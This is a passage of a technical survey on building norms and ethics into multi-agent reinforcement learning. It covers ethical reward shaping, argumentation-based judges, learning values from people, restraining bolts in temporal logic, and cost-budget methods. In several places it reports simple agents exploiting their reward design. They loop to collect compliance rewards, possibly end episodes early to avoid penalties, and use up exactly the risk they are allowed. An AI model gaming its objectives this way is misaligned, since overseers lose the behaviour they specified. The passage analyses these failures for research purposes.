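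- Maximin: raise the lowest level, min uᵢ. This principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and Woodgate and Ajmeri have also worked with a colleague on agents that follow Rawlsian ethics.
- Egalitarianism: reduce the total distance from equality, Σ |uᵢ − μ|.

After each action, the agent gives itself a sanction for each principle, depending on whether the corresponding measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. It averages the three sanctions into F and learns from r + F, where r is its ordinary reward, so the ethical weight is in effect fixed at 1.

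Suppose three agents have 5, 2 and 2 berries, and each sanction is +1, 0 or −1. The first agent gives a berry to the second, leaving 4, 3 and 2. The total is still 9, so the utilitarian sanction is 0. The smallest holding is still 2, so the maximin sanction is also 0, even though one of the worst-off agents has gained. The distance from equality falls from 4 to 2, which earns +1. The agent's overall sanction is the average of the three, 1/3.

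In the test environment, each agent can gather berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. An episode ends when every agent has died or after 200 steps. The averages were:

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Fewest berries held by any agent | Total berries | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
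| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

Maximin agents barely improved the position of the worst-off, while egalitarian agents improved it by more than half. The berry example suggests that this is because the maximin sanction changes only when the lowest level does, so it often gives agents no guidance, while the egalitarian sanction responds to many more helpful acts.

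Utilitarian agents also missed their own target, since the maximin society ended with more berries in total. The utilitarian society accumulated berries at the highest rate of the five, about 0.77 per step (total berries divided by episode length), but it died out sooner than the maximin society.

Combining the principles gave the lowest inequality and the longest episodes, but only by 0.01 and 0.65 steps respectively. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and report averages with no measure of spread, so these gaps may be noise. The improvement over egoism for the worst-off is more noticeable. The method also requires each agent to know how everyone else is doing. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave two cases for future work: agents that have to infer this from what they can see, and societies whose members follow different principles.

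### Judges that weigh arguments

A fixed formula cannot account for excuses that its designer did not anticipate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes and extends AJAR, a framework that computes the reward with judges, which are programs that reason about the circumstances. Each judge is responsible for one moral value and holds a set of arguments that are for, against or neutral towards the agent's conduct, along with a list of which arguments attack which.

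1. After the agent acts, the judge selects the arguments that apply to the resulting situation.
2. It works out which of them survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it or if other surviving arguments defeat all its attackers.
3. It counts the surviving arguments for the conduct, p, and against it, c. One possible score is p / (p + c), or 1/2 if both counts are zero.
4. An aggregation function combines the scores from all the judges with the reward for the agent's own task.

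At the shared store, a judge for beneficence might hold the argument "A took C's food" against A. The neutral argument "A had gathered nothing today" attacks it, and "A had apples left from yesterday" attacks that excuse. The scores are:

| Arguments that apply | Arguments that survive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A took C's food | A took C's food | 0 |
| The same, and A had gathered nothing today | A had gathered nothing today | 1/2 |
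| Both of these, and A had apples left from yesterday | A took C's food; A had apples left from yesterday | 0 |

People can read the graph to see why the judge gave a score, which a bare number wouldn't show them. But the scoring rule counts arguments without weighing them, so two trivial arguments for A and one grave argument against it would produce a score of 2/3. Alcaraz also describes the aggregation method as somewhat arbitrary and points out that having a single judge for each value leaves no room for disagreement about that value.

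Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, uses arguments from several stakeholders about the same norm. The idea comes from Jiminy, an earlier system that advises an agent on which actions it may take. A software model represents each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, and the system combines their arguments into one graph. For a norm against stopping on the road, the taxi company's model might include an argument that taxis are exempt and another that the exemption doesn't cover off-duty taxis. The agent receives −1 if it has not complied with the norm and the norm still applies after all the arguments are considered, and 0 otherwise.

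Pooling arguments, unlike taking a vote, can take account of a stakeholder in the minority who knows something that defeats everyone else's case. When arguments attack each other and neither side prevails, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the norm's status is still undecided, the system sets the norm aside and does not punish the agent. Whoever writes the ranking or the arguments therefore has considerable power. Alcaraz warns that stakeholders may hold back arguments that reveal sensitive information, for example about how a manufacturer's product works.

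AJAR originally covered several learning agents, but Alcaraz presents a simplified version with one learner, and π-NoCCHIO also supervises one. In a group, each agent's judge would need arguments about what the others did. For example, A might be excused for taking food because B would have taken it anyway, and B might be excused for the same reason, so neither would be held at fault when C goes hungry.

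### Learning values from people

Writing formulas and arguments by hand requires someone to state the values explicitly. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) describes the alternative of inferring moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or text, which may capture values that people find hard to put into rules. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a model learns a reward that predicts their choices. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers outcome x to outcome y is

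P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r is the learned reward.

Suppose ten raters compare a day when A takes from the store with a day when A leaves it alone. Six gather apples and prefer taking, and four depend on the store and prefer leaving it alone. The reward that best fits their answers is higher for taking by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward takes every day, just as it would if nearly everyone had preferred taking. Disagreement makes the gap smaller, but with only two options, the size of the gap doesn't affect which one is best. With four gatherers and six people who depend on the store, the agent would never take.

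When an ethical reward is learned from preference data, the choice of raters partly determines which values it encodes. Tennant and colleagues criticize preference data for this, and also because the resulting values are implicit and can't be inspected directly. Their own formulas can be inspected, but the designers also chose those values, and fewer people were involved in the choice.

The ethical reward can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues applied this method to Pac-Man. From demonstrations by players who avoided eating ghosts, the system learned a weight of about −0.97 for eating them. It also learned positive weights for eating dots, which is an ordinary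 part of playing the game. Another component switched between a policy trained on these learned rewards and one trained on the game's own score.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward mixes ethics with ordinary play and so provides no separate standard for judging whether the behaviour is moral. This problem is general because people demonstrating a task pursue their own goals and respect their values at the same time. A designer who wants to apply lexicographic priority or find an ethical weight would first have to separate those values from those goals.

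Agents can also learn from one another's approval. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) reports that, in simulated populations of 100 agents sharing a limited resource, agents that learned from praise and blame did only marginally better than agents that did not learn and changed only through evolution. Even effective social sanctions would pass on whatever the group already approves of. Woodgate and Ajmeri argue for building in ethical principles because agents that copy existing behaviour without evaluating it may perpetuate existing injustices.

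### What a single number can express

All these methods end in numbers, and philosophers distinguish several things that a moral number might mean. Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that different moral theories share. They separate four main categories:

- Right and wrong are verdicts on actions. They do not come in degrees.
- Good and bad do come in degrees, and something can be neutral.
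- A fitting response gets things right, including the consideration behind it. Donating to a medical charity because people are dying is fitting, while donating in order to look good is not.
- A reason counts for or against an action, and several reasons can bear on the same one.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that because a reward comes in degrees, it can represent how good an action is, or perhaps how strong a reason is, but not whether an action is right or wrong. Actions can be judged right or wrong only through the policy: an action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward. A morally right action may still not be a fitting response, since an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason.

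The distinction matters in practice when a designer turns a prohibition into a penalty and adds it to the agent's own payoff. The deontological penalty in the language-model experiments subtracts 3 points for a wrong action, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

Their other objection is that a single moral reward allows an act to be good in only one respect. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, so the rescuer owes the friend an apology. A reward of 99 for the rescue might combine 100 for the child's life with −1 for the broken promise, but it could equally describe a slightly less valuable rescue with no promise involved. The agent would act correctly in both cases, but nobody could tell from the reward which reasons applied.

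The natural reply is to give the agent a separate reward for each moral consideration. Knoks and Slavkovik find this in newer work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, where each value has its own reward and the agent follows a fixed order of priority. They regard it as a clear improvement, since each component can represent a different reason. One problem they raise is that the order includes the agent's own achievement among the values. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes choose its own success over behaving morally.

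The fixed order is also too rigid. Saving a child matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping a promise can matter more than doing a stranger a trivial favour. An agent that always puts others' welfare first would break the promise in both cases. A weighted sum could handle both. If the favour is worth 0.1, the promise 1 and the child's life 100, the agent would break the promise to save the child but not to do the favour. However, a weighted sum also lets enough trivial favours outweigh a life, which lexicographic priority is meant to prevent. The designer could let the priorities depend on the situation, but would then have to specify which situations call for which order.

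## Writing norms in logic and training agents on violations

Designers can use logic to specify precisely how an agent should act in different situations. For example, a rule might allow an agent to take from a shared store when it has nothing to eat, but not when it has enough. A designer can write this rule as a formula that people can read and check, and a program can then turn the formula into a reward signal. Nearly all the results on this approach concern a single learner in an environment where no other agent is learning.

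### Obligations and time

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. Its basic statements are:

- O(α | β): α is obligatory when β holds.
- F(α | β): α is forbidden when β holds, which means the same as O(not α | β).
- P(α | β): α is permitted when β holds. In the work described here, a permission is always an exception to some other norm.

"Do not take from the store when you have enough" becomes F(take | enough).

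Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events. The version for finite traces suits reinforcement learning because training usually runs in episodes that end. A trace lists, for each step, which simple statements are true at that step. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four main operators:

- next φ: φ is true at the following step.
- φ until ψ: ψ is true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it.
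- eventually φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- always φ: φ is true now and at every later step.

The formula "always (if enough, then not take)" doesn't express the store norm as an obligation, although it is true of every trace on which A complies. If A takes an apple anyway, the formula is false, but the norm is still in force and A has broken it. Because the formula describes only perfect conduct, it also can't specify what A should do after a breach.

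Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore represent each norm by its violation condition, the formula that becomes true when someone breaks the norm. For the store norm, this is "eventually (enough and take)". They follow the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something that necessarily brings a sanction if it is not fulfilled, and in reinforcement learning that sanction can be a numerical penalty.

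### From a sentence to a penalty

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that monitors a learning agent and gives it extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a temporal formula. The name comes from a Star Wars device that makes droids obey. The normative version of 2024 instead penalises the agent for each violation. For the store norm, it works as follows.

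1. **Labels.** A labelling function marks each step with the statements that are true of it: "enough" if A holds all the apples it needs, "take" if A's action is to take one from the store.
2. **Formula.** The designer writes the violation condition, "eventually (enough and take)".
3. **Automaton.** Software converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one set of labels at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. This one has two states, "no violation" and "violation", and moves to the second when a step has both labels.
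4. **Extended state.** The automaton's state q joins the ordinary state s, so that A learns what to do in each pair (q, s).
5. **Penalty.** When the automaton enters "violation", A receives R(s, a) − r instead of R(s, a). Any r above 1 is enough to deter A.
6. **Reset.** The automaton returns to "no violation". Without this step it would stay in "violation", and A would pay r from then on whatever it did, with no reason to avoid a second offence.

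The fourth step matters for norms that need a memory. Suppose A must give an apple back before sunset if it takes one. The violation condition is "eventually (take and (not give back until sunset))", and the automaton has three states:

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No debt | Taking an apple leads to "debt" |
| Debt | Giving one back leads to "no debt"; sunset leads to "violation" |
| Violation | A pays the penalty, and the automaton resets to "no debt" |

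Two afternoons can look the same to A even if it owes an apple on only one of them. Adding the automaton's state to A's own lets A tell them apart, so an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can learn when to return an apple. The formula has a loophole, because returning one apple meets the obligation however many A has taken. Writing a norm in logic makes such mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

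In the original design, the labels could come from sensors that the agent lacks. For example, a robot must serve every guest at a party exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The bolt has information about ages and past servings, while the robot receives only the automaton's state and the reward. De Giacomo and colleagues also attached the same bolt to two players of the video game Breakout, one that could only move and one that could also shoot. Both learned to clear the bricks column by column from left to right.

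De Giacomo and colleagues proved that learning on the extended states is enough to find the best policy, assuming that the next labels depend only on the agent's own state, the automaton's state and the action. This assumption fails if A can't see how many apples it holds. Whether A has enough now depends on whether it had enough a moment ago, but the automaton for F(take | enough) is in the same state either way. A would do better by keeping count, which a policy based on the current state alone cannot do. The later versions avoid this by computing the labels from states that the agent observes.

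### Why paying for compliance fails

A conditional norm such as "if β, then α" counts as satisfied whenever β is false. A bolt that rewards compliance therefore also rewards the agent at every step where the norm doesn't apply, and a longer episode brings more of these rewards. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles to collect them in their experiments.

Their worked example has a travelling merchant who earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it sells at the market. The norm forbids cutting wood. Bandits are attacking the merchant, who can fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which never works and ends the episode after 15 attempts with a loss of 50. With discount factor γ, its three plans have these values:

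| Plan | With a reward r for every compliant step | With a penalty r for every violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and sell ore only | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ |
| Gather and sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴ |
| Stay with the bandits | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ | −50γ¹⁵ |

If γ = 0.9 and agents are rewarded for compliance, the lawful plan beats cutting wood only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1, and it beats staying with the bandits only if r < 60.0, so no reward meets both conditions. With penalties, the first condition is the same, but the lawful plan beats staying with the bandits for every r, because it is worth about 75 and staying is worth about −10 whatever r is, so any penalty above 103.1 works.

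### Exceptions, deadlines and duties after a breach

The same paper tests harder norms on a larger map, where the merchant gathers wood and ore on its way to the market. Without norms, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights any bandits it meets.

To create an exception, the designer adds a second formula with a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant received a penalty of 100 for cutting wood and a reward of 100 for cutting wood while carrying none, so it cut wood exactly once. The two amounts have to match, because a larger reward would give the merchant a net reward for using its permission.

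Obligations with deadlines come in two kinds. An achievement obligation requires α at least once before the deadline δ, and its violation condition is "eventually (β and (not α until δ))", where β is the trigger. A maintenance obligation requires α at every step until the deadline, and its violation condition is "eventually (β and (not δ until not α))". An agent that breaks a maintenance obligation is still under it, so the automaton returns to its previous state instead of starting again. With a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market by sunset, the merchant chose a shorter and less profitable route.

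A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after someone has broken another norm, as in "if you took, give back". Suppose A pays 1 for taking when it has enough and another 2 for failing to return the apple. Taking gains A an apple worth 1, and returning it loses that apple again. Without discounting, the totals are:

- Leave the store alone: 0.
- Take and give back: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
- Take and keep: 1 − 1 − 2 = −2.

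A does best by taking nothing from the store, but if it has already taken an apple, it does better to return it than to keep it. This is true only because each norm has its own penalty. If the designer joined both norms into one formula with one penalty, the first breach would incur the whole penalty, and A would gain nothing by returning the apple.

The merchant behaved the same way under two norms: avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if attacked there, surrender your goods (penalty 120). The researchers designed the map so that the merchant had to cross one dangerous area. It surrendered its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area that it could have crossed.

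### Computing the penalties from a ranking

In 2024, the researchers found their penalties by trial and error. This becomes difficult when norms conflict, because the sizes of the penalties then determine which norm the agent breaks. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) lets the designer rank the norms and computes the penalties from the ranking. It adapts the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, with a separate objective for each norm.

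The algorithm first finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties. It then picks the one that minimises violations under lexicographic priority, taking the norms in ranked order and the agent's own task last. Linear programming finds the smallest penalties that make this policy beat all the others. The authors proved that such a policy always exists and that any policy optimal under the computed penalties respects the ranking. If every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, a single policy minimises the violations of every norm.

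The guarantee covers the discounted number of violations, so an agent may still commit more violations in total than necessary. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts as 0.35. An agent that minimises the discounted number would therefore choose two violations ten steps from now, which together count as 0.70, over one violation now.

In the main experiment, the top norm was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. Under the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Under both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided another, even though the route through the other area offered more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm had the smaller penalty, probably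 because the merchant already had an incentive to sell its goods and needed little more. For the contrary-to-duty pair, the algorithm returned penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, while the hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were about 1.7 times as large.

Learning each norm separately also lets the designer switch norms on and off. When permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps, the merchant passed the first tree and cut wood from the second.

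All this takes a lot of computation. Computing two penalties for the conflict experiment, which used a small map, took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each new automaton multiplies the number of states. Ten norms with three-state automata can multiply it by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

### Norms in Pac-Man

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends restraining bolts to neural networks. The network receives the automata's states as extra inputs. The researchers could not compute the penalties exactly, so they searched for good ones. For each set of norms, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 and trained five policies per trial. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search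 for one set of norms would take about 2,500 core-hours if every run were that long.

The test game was Pac-Man, in which the player earns 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for winning and 200 for eating a ghost while the ghosts are scared, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. The researchers combined several norms:

- Vegan: never eat a ghost.
- Vegetarian: the same, with permission to eat the blue ghost.
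- Hungry: eat a ghost before reaching 100 points.
- Stop: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn.

They trained with PPO and with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. Each result below averages 20 separately trained policies, with violations counted per game:

| Norms | Algorithm | "Hungry" violations | "Vegan" violations | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85% | 1,498 |
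| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan, stop | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

The "hungry" norm ranked above the conflicting "vegan" norm, so a player who respects the ranking eats exactly one ghost per game. PPO came very close to this. It also learned the contrary-to-duty norm, which requires stopping after eating a ghost, and violated it only about three times in a thousand games.

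The DQN result for the same two norms looks like the merchant's problem in reverse. Any game that reaches 100 points breaks at least one of the norms, but violations of the two total only 0.499 per game. Pac-Man therefore broke neither norm in at least half of all games, and those games must have ended before he reached 100 points. Losing early avoids both penalties, but it is unclear from the figures whether the networks learned to lose for this reason or just played badly. The penalties also came from a search that used PPO. Even so, penalising violations removes the incentive to prolong an episode and can create an incentive to end it early.

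On "vegan", the bolts had 0.005 to 0.009 violations per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two rival methods that rely on a hand-written model of the game. On "vegetarian", the methods were about equal. The bolts also had more training data. Networks that learned from screen images could follow "vegan", "vegetarian" and, less reliably, "hungry", but training failed when "hungry" and "vegan" conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay between missing a ghost and being penalized for it at 100 points.

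### When strict priority goes wrong

The 2026 paper also abandons strict ranking. Suppose the top norm for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk and staying in the garage carries none, so under lexicographic priority the car never leaves, however small the risk, even when a passenger needs a ride or lower norms require it to move. Ethical embedding has a similar problem. The ethical weight must exceed g/d, so it becomes enormous when the smallest ethical loss d is a one-in-a-million risk.

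The researchers instead score each candidate policy by

(score / highest possible score) + Σᵢ b^w(i) · cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and falls towards 0 as violations increase, and w(i) is larger for more important norms. A very large b reproduces strict priority. With "hungry" one rank above "vegetarian", b is an exchange rate. At b = 10, which the researchers used, one percentage point of compliance with "hungry" is worth ten points of compliance with "vegetarian". When they increased b, compliance with "hungry" improved only marginally, while compliance with "vegetarian" became much worse.

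The garage is a thought experiment, but the Pac-Man comparison measured a milder form of the same effect. Because the remedy uses a weighted sum, enough minor gains can outweigh a serious violation, and someone has to choose b.

### Checking obligations with a logic of agency

A different approach uses stit logic, short for "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every future that the agent's action leaves open. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) use this idea to define obligation in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where an agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal policies guarantee. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground". These obligations follow from the agent's reward rather than being added from outside, as they are with a restraining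 bolt.

To check whether an agent has a given obligation, their program finds the optimal policy, deletes every action that this policy doesn't use, and passes what remains to a probabilistic model checker. It computes the exact probability that the statement is true, without sampling. On a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each reported check took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. The method can also test contrary-to-duty obligations by forcing the agent into a violation and checking what it ought to do from there. But unlike a restraining bolt, the method requires a model with known transition probabilities.

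If the optimal policy fails the check, a second algorithm changes the policy but not the reward. Let f(π) be the probability that policy π satisfies the requirement, V(π) its expected return, and ρ the required probability. If f(π) < ρ, the algorithm's next update moves the policy in the direction that increases f fastest. Otherwise, it moves the policy in the direction that increases V fastest.

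In the test, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in strong wind, and each move goes in the chosen direction only 70% of the time. The policy with the highest return, 142, almost always took the drone over the playground. Updating along the average of the two directions made the drone avoid the playground almost always but reduced its return to just under 110. The alternating method ended with a return of almost 120 and a probability of avoiding the playground near the required 0.75. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count this as an improvement of almost 10%, but the drone gained it by using up the risk it was allowed, crossing the playground on about one flight in four. The method doesn't reward additional safety above the threshold, whereas a restraining bolt penalizes every violation.

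Defining an agent's obligations as whatever its optimal policy guarantees also creates a conceptual problem, because a designer then can't impose an obligation that the optimal policy violates. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, answer that there are two rewards, an explicit one for the mission and an implicit one behind the obligation. They admit that this can become circular. If no step-by-step reward captures the obligation, a logical formula has to specify which futures are best, and the implicit reward then explains nothing beyond the formula.

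Makarova and Abbas's own algorithm considers only actions that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, and it switches to a new action if this raises the return. They proved that it always reaches a policy that no single allowed change can improve, though a better policy may still exist. In a six-state grid, the algorithm missed the best policy, but with the most favourable amount of random exploration, it found that policy in 42 of 100 runs on the harder of two formulas. They treat any other agents as part of the environment's randomness.

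### What several learners add

With several learners, a norm can apply to what they do together. Suppose A and B must not empty the store, and each pays r if both take an apple. Leaving the store alone pays 0, taking alone pays 1, and taking together pays 1 − r. If B always took, any r above 1 would keep A away. When both learn, two of the equilibria have one agent taking and the other leaving the store alone. In a third, each takes with probability p, where

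1 − pr = 0, so p = 1/r.

The share of days on which both take is then 1/r², which is one in four if r is 2 and one in a hundred if r is 10. No finite penalty rules out violations in every equilibrium.

The designer could replace the joint norm with a separate norm for each agent, but "never take" for both would also forbid the harmless case where only one agent takes. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns filters that block actions, also notes that splitting a shared requirement into one for each agent can rule out coordinated actions that the best policy needs.

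Norms can also refer to what others do. "If B takes an apple, replace it" requires a label for B's action, and A may not see that action from among the trees. The norm also lets B impose a duty on A at will. If A always complies, B can take an apple whenever it wants and A has to supply another. Deontic logic can express some of these situations. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) derives obligations for several agents with incomplete information from how desirable and how likely the outcomes of their actions are. However, this is a system for reasoning about obligations, not for training agents.

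Another problem is that the 2025 algorithm computes penalties assuming fixed transition probabilities, but from A's perspective these change whenever B changes its policy. A penalty that was just large enough before the change may then be too small.

The number of automaton states also multiplies across norms and agents. If two agents each have ten norms, and each norm has a three-state automaton, the combined automaton can have 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion, not counting the states of the world. According to *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026), standard methods need memory and time that grow exponentially with the number of agents. Its method computes a lower bound on the probability that the agents satisfy a temporal formula, without building the joint state space.

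*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) is the closest extension to several learners. Each agent has its own temporal formula and a required probability of satisfying it. The formulas become automata that run in parallel, and at the end of an episode each agent receives a reward of 1 if its formula was satisfied and 0 if not. An agent's expected reward therefore equals its probability of satisfying its formula. Because the reward comes only once, at the end, agents also have no incentive to prolong an episode.

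An equilibrium always exists in these games, but agents may fall short of their required probabilities in equilibrium, so the researchers test the trained policies separately. They run n new episodes, and with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent's true success rate is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the measured rate. The agent passes only if the whole interval around its measured rate lies above its required probability.

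In a repeated Stag Hunt, the agents hunted the stag together as required in every test episode, and no agent could find a way to do better alone. The results were less clear in Commons Harvest, where players gather apples from a shared orchard and can zap one another. One player's formula required it to collect at least one apple and never be zapped, with a probability of at least 0.8. The player succeeded in 81.7% of test episodes but did not pass, because the interval around that figure, 77.4% to 86.0%, extended below 80%. The policies were also unstable. When players retrained one at a time against fixed opponents, their success probabilities rose by a total of 0.206, about four times the tolerance of 0.05. The only algorithm with a convergence proof finished only on the Stag Hunt and ran out of time after 96 hours on everything else.

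These formulas also express goals, not norms. Never being zapped is a player's goal for itself. The corresponding norm, never to zap anyone, would belong in the other players' formulas.

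## Limiting behaviour with cost budgets and action filters

An agent penalised for breaking a norm will still break it if it gains enough by doing so. Two other methods limit violations directly. A cost budget caps the expected total of violations, and the learning algorithm searches for policies that stay under the cap. A shield blocks or replaces a forbidden action before the agent carries it out. Engineers developed both methods for physical safety, such as keeping robots from colliding, and nearly all the experiments below concern that. The same mathematics applies if the cost counts norm violations, such as apples wrongly taken.

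### Whose budget it is

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, formulate the problem for several learners as a constrained Markov game. It adds a cost Cᵢ(s, aᵢ) and a budget cᵢ for each agent i to an ordinary Markov game. A joint policy π is feasible, meaning allowed, if every agent's expected discounted cost stays within its budget:

Jᵢ(π) = E[ Cᵢ⁰ + γ Cᵢ¹ + γ² Cᵢ² + … ] ≤ cᵢ for every agent i.

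The agents look for the feasible joint policy with the highest return. Gu and colleagues assume that all the agents share one reward, so the same policy is best for every agent.

Each cost depends on the state and the agent's own action. Other agents can still raise it by changing the state, for example when a car runs a red light and the resulting traffic endangers somebody later. In the shared store, "A took an apple" fits this form. "C went hungry" depends on both agents' actions at once, so it fits more naturally as a single team cost with a joint budget.

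Suppose each episode is one day, and A and B may each take wrongly in at most 10% of episodes. C then goes hungry with probability

P(A takes) + P(B takes) − P(both take).

If both agents use their whole budgets and take independently, C goes hungry in 19% of episodes, as calculated earlier. The figure falls to 10% if they always take in the same episodes and rises to 20% if they always take in different ones. Neither agent exceeds its budget in any of these cases. Ten such gatherers taking independently would leave C hungry in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of episodes.

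A joint budget can cap C's hunger itself at 10% of episodes, but it doesn't determine how A and B divide that allowance. A could take in 10% of episodes and B never, or the reverse, or each could take independently in about 5.1%. If A and B have separate rewards, each of these splits is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy without breaking the shared limit. This definition doesn't favour the even split. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm that lets agents learning separately provably approach such an equilibrium. It covers potential games, where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. The agents must start within the limit, which they could do at the store by taking nothing.

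Both kinds of budget limit an average, which is much weaker than a prohibition. A could use its 10% by taking on every tenth day, or on every day for one month in ten. If C is ill in one episode in ten, A could take in exactly those episodes. Only a budget of zero prohibits taking, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

### A price that rises and falls

The usual way to train agents under a budget d is the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit into a price λ, called the multiplier, and the agents maximise

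J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected cost. After each policy update, the algorithm also updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they stay below it. An ethical weight, by contrast, stays fixed while the agents learn.

Suppose A is the only gatherer, with d = 0.1, η = 0.1 and a starting price of 0, and always switches at once to the best policy for the current price. Taking earns 1 minus the price λ, so A takes every day while λ is below 1. Each such day raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and after 12 days it reaches 1.08. A then stops, and λ falls by 0.01 a day, reaching 0.99 nine days later. A takes once more, λ returns to 1.08, and the cycle repeats. A now takes one day in ten, which meets the budget. But its policy on any given day is either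 "always take" or "never take", so a designer who stops training while λ is below 1 gets "always take".

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove that over K updates the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK), because every unit of cost above the limit raises the penalty weight λ. In the example, A exceeds its limit by a total of 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 in the first 12 days, which equals the rise in λ divided by η, or 1.08/0.1. If λ grows more slowly than K, the long-run average meets the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg note that this result does not bound the number of episodes with violations or prove that the policy converges.

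Several agents create a further difficulty. Let A and B share the reward for all apples taken, and let λ be the price of C's hunger. If they take independently with probabilities p and q, their joint policy is worth

p + q − λ (p + q − pq),

apart from a constant. Below λ = 2 the best choice is for both to take every day, and above it the best choice is for neither ever to take. The best independent policies within a 10% limit have each agent taking in about 5.1% of episodes, and no price makes those policies optimal. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge this general gap: when agents act separately, the best policy at the best price can miss the best policy within the budget.

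### Small steps within the budget

Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms that later papers still use as baselines. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds Lagrange multipliers to MAPPO. MACPO instead enforces the budgets in every update, using a trust region, which limits how far a policy may move in one step. The agents update one after another in random order. Each update selects the policy that most improves the predicted team return while staying within the agent's trust region and keeping its predicted cost within budget. It leaves some room in the budget for the changes that earlier agents have just made.

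The method rests on a bound for each agent's cost after the update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν · Σₕ Dₕ.

The predicted change depends only on the agent's own new policy, and Dₕ measures the largest change in agent h's policy in any state. From this, Gu and colleagues prove that the return never falls and that every joint policy during training stays within budget. The budget guarantee holds only if the first joint policy is within budget.

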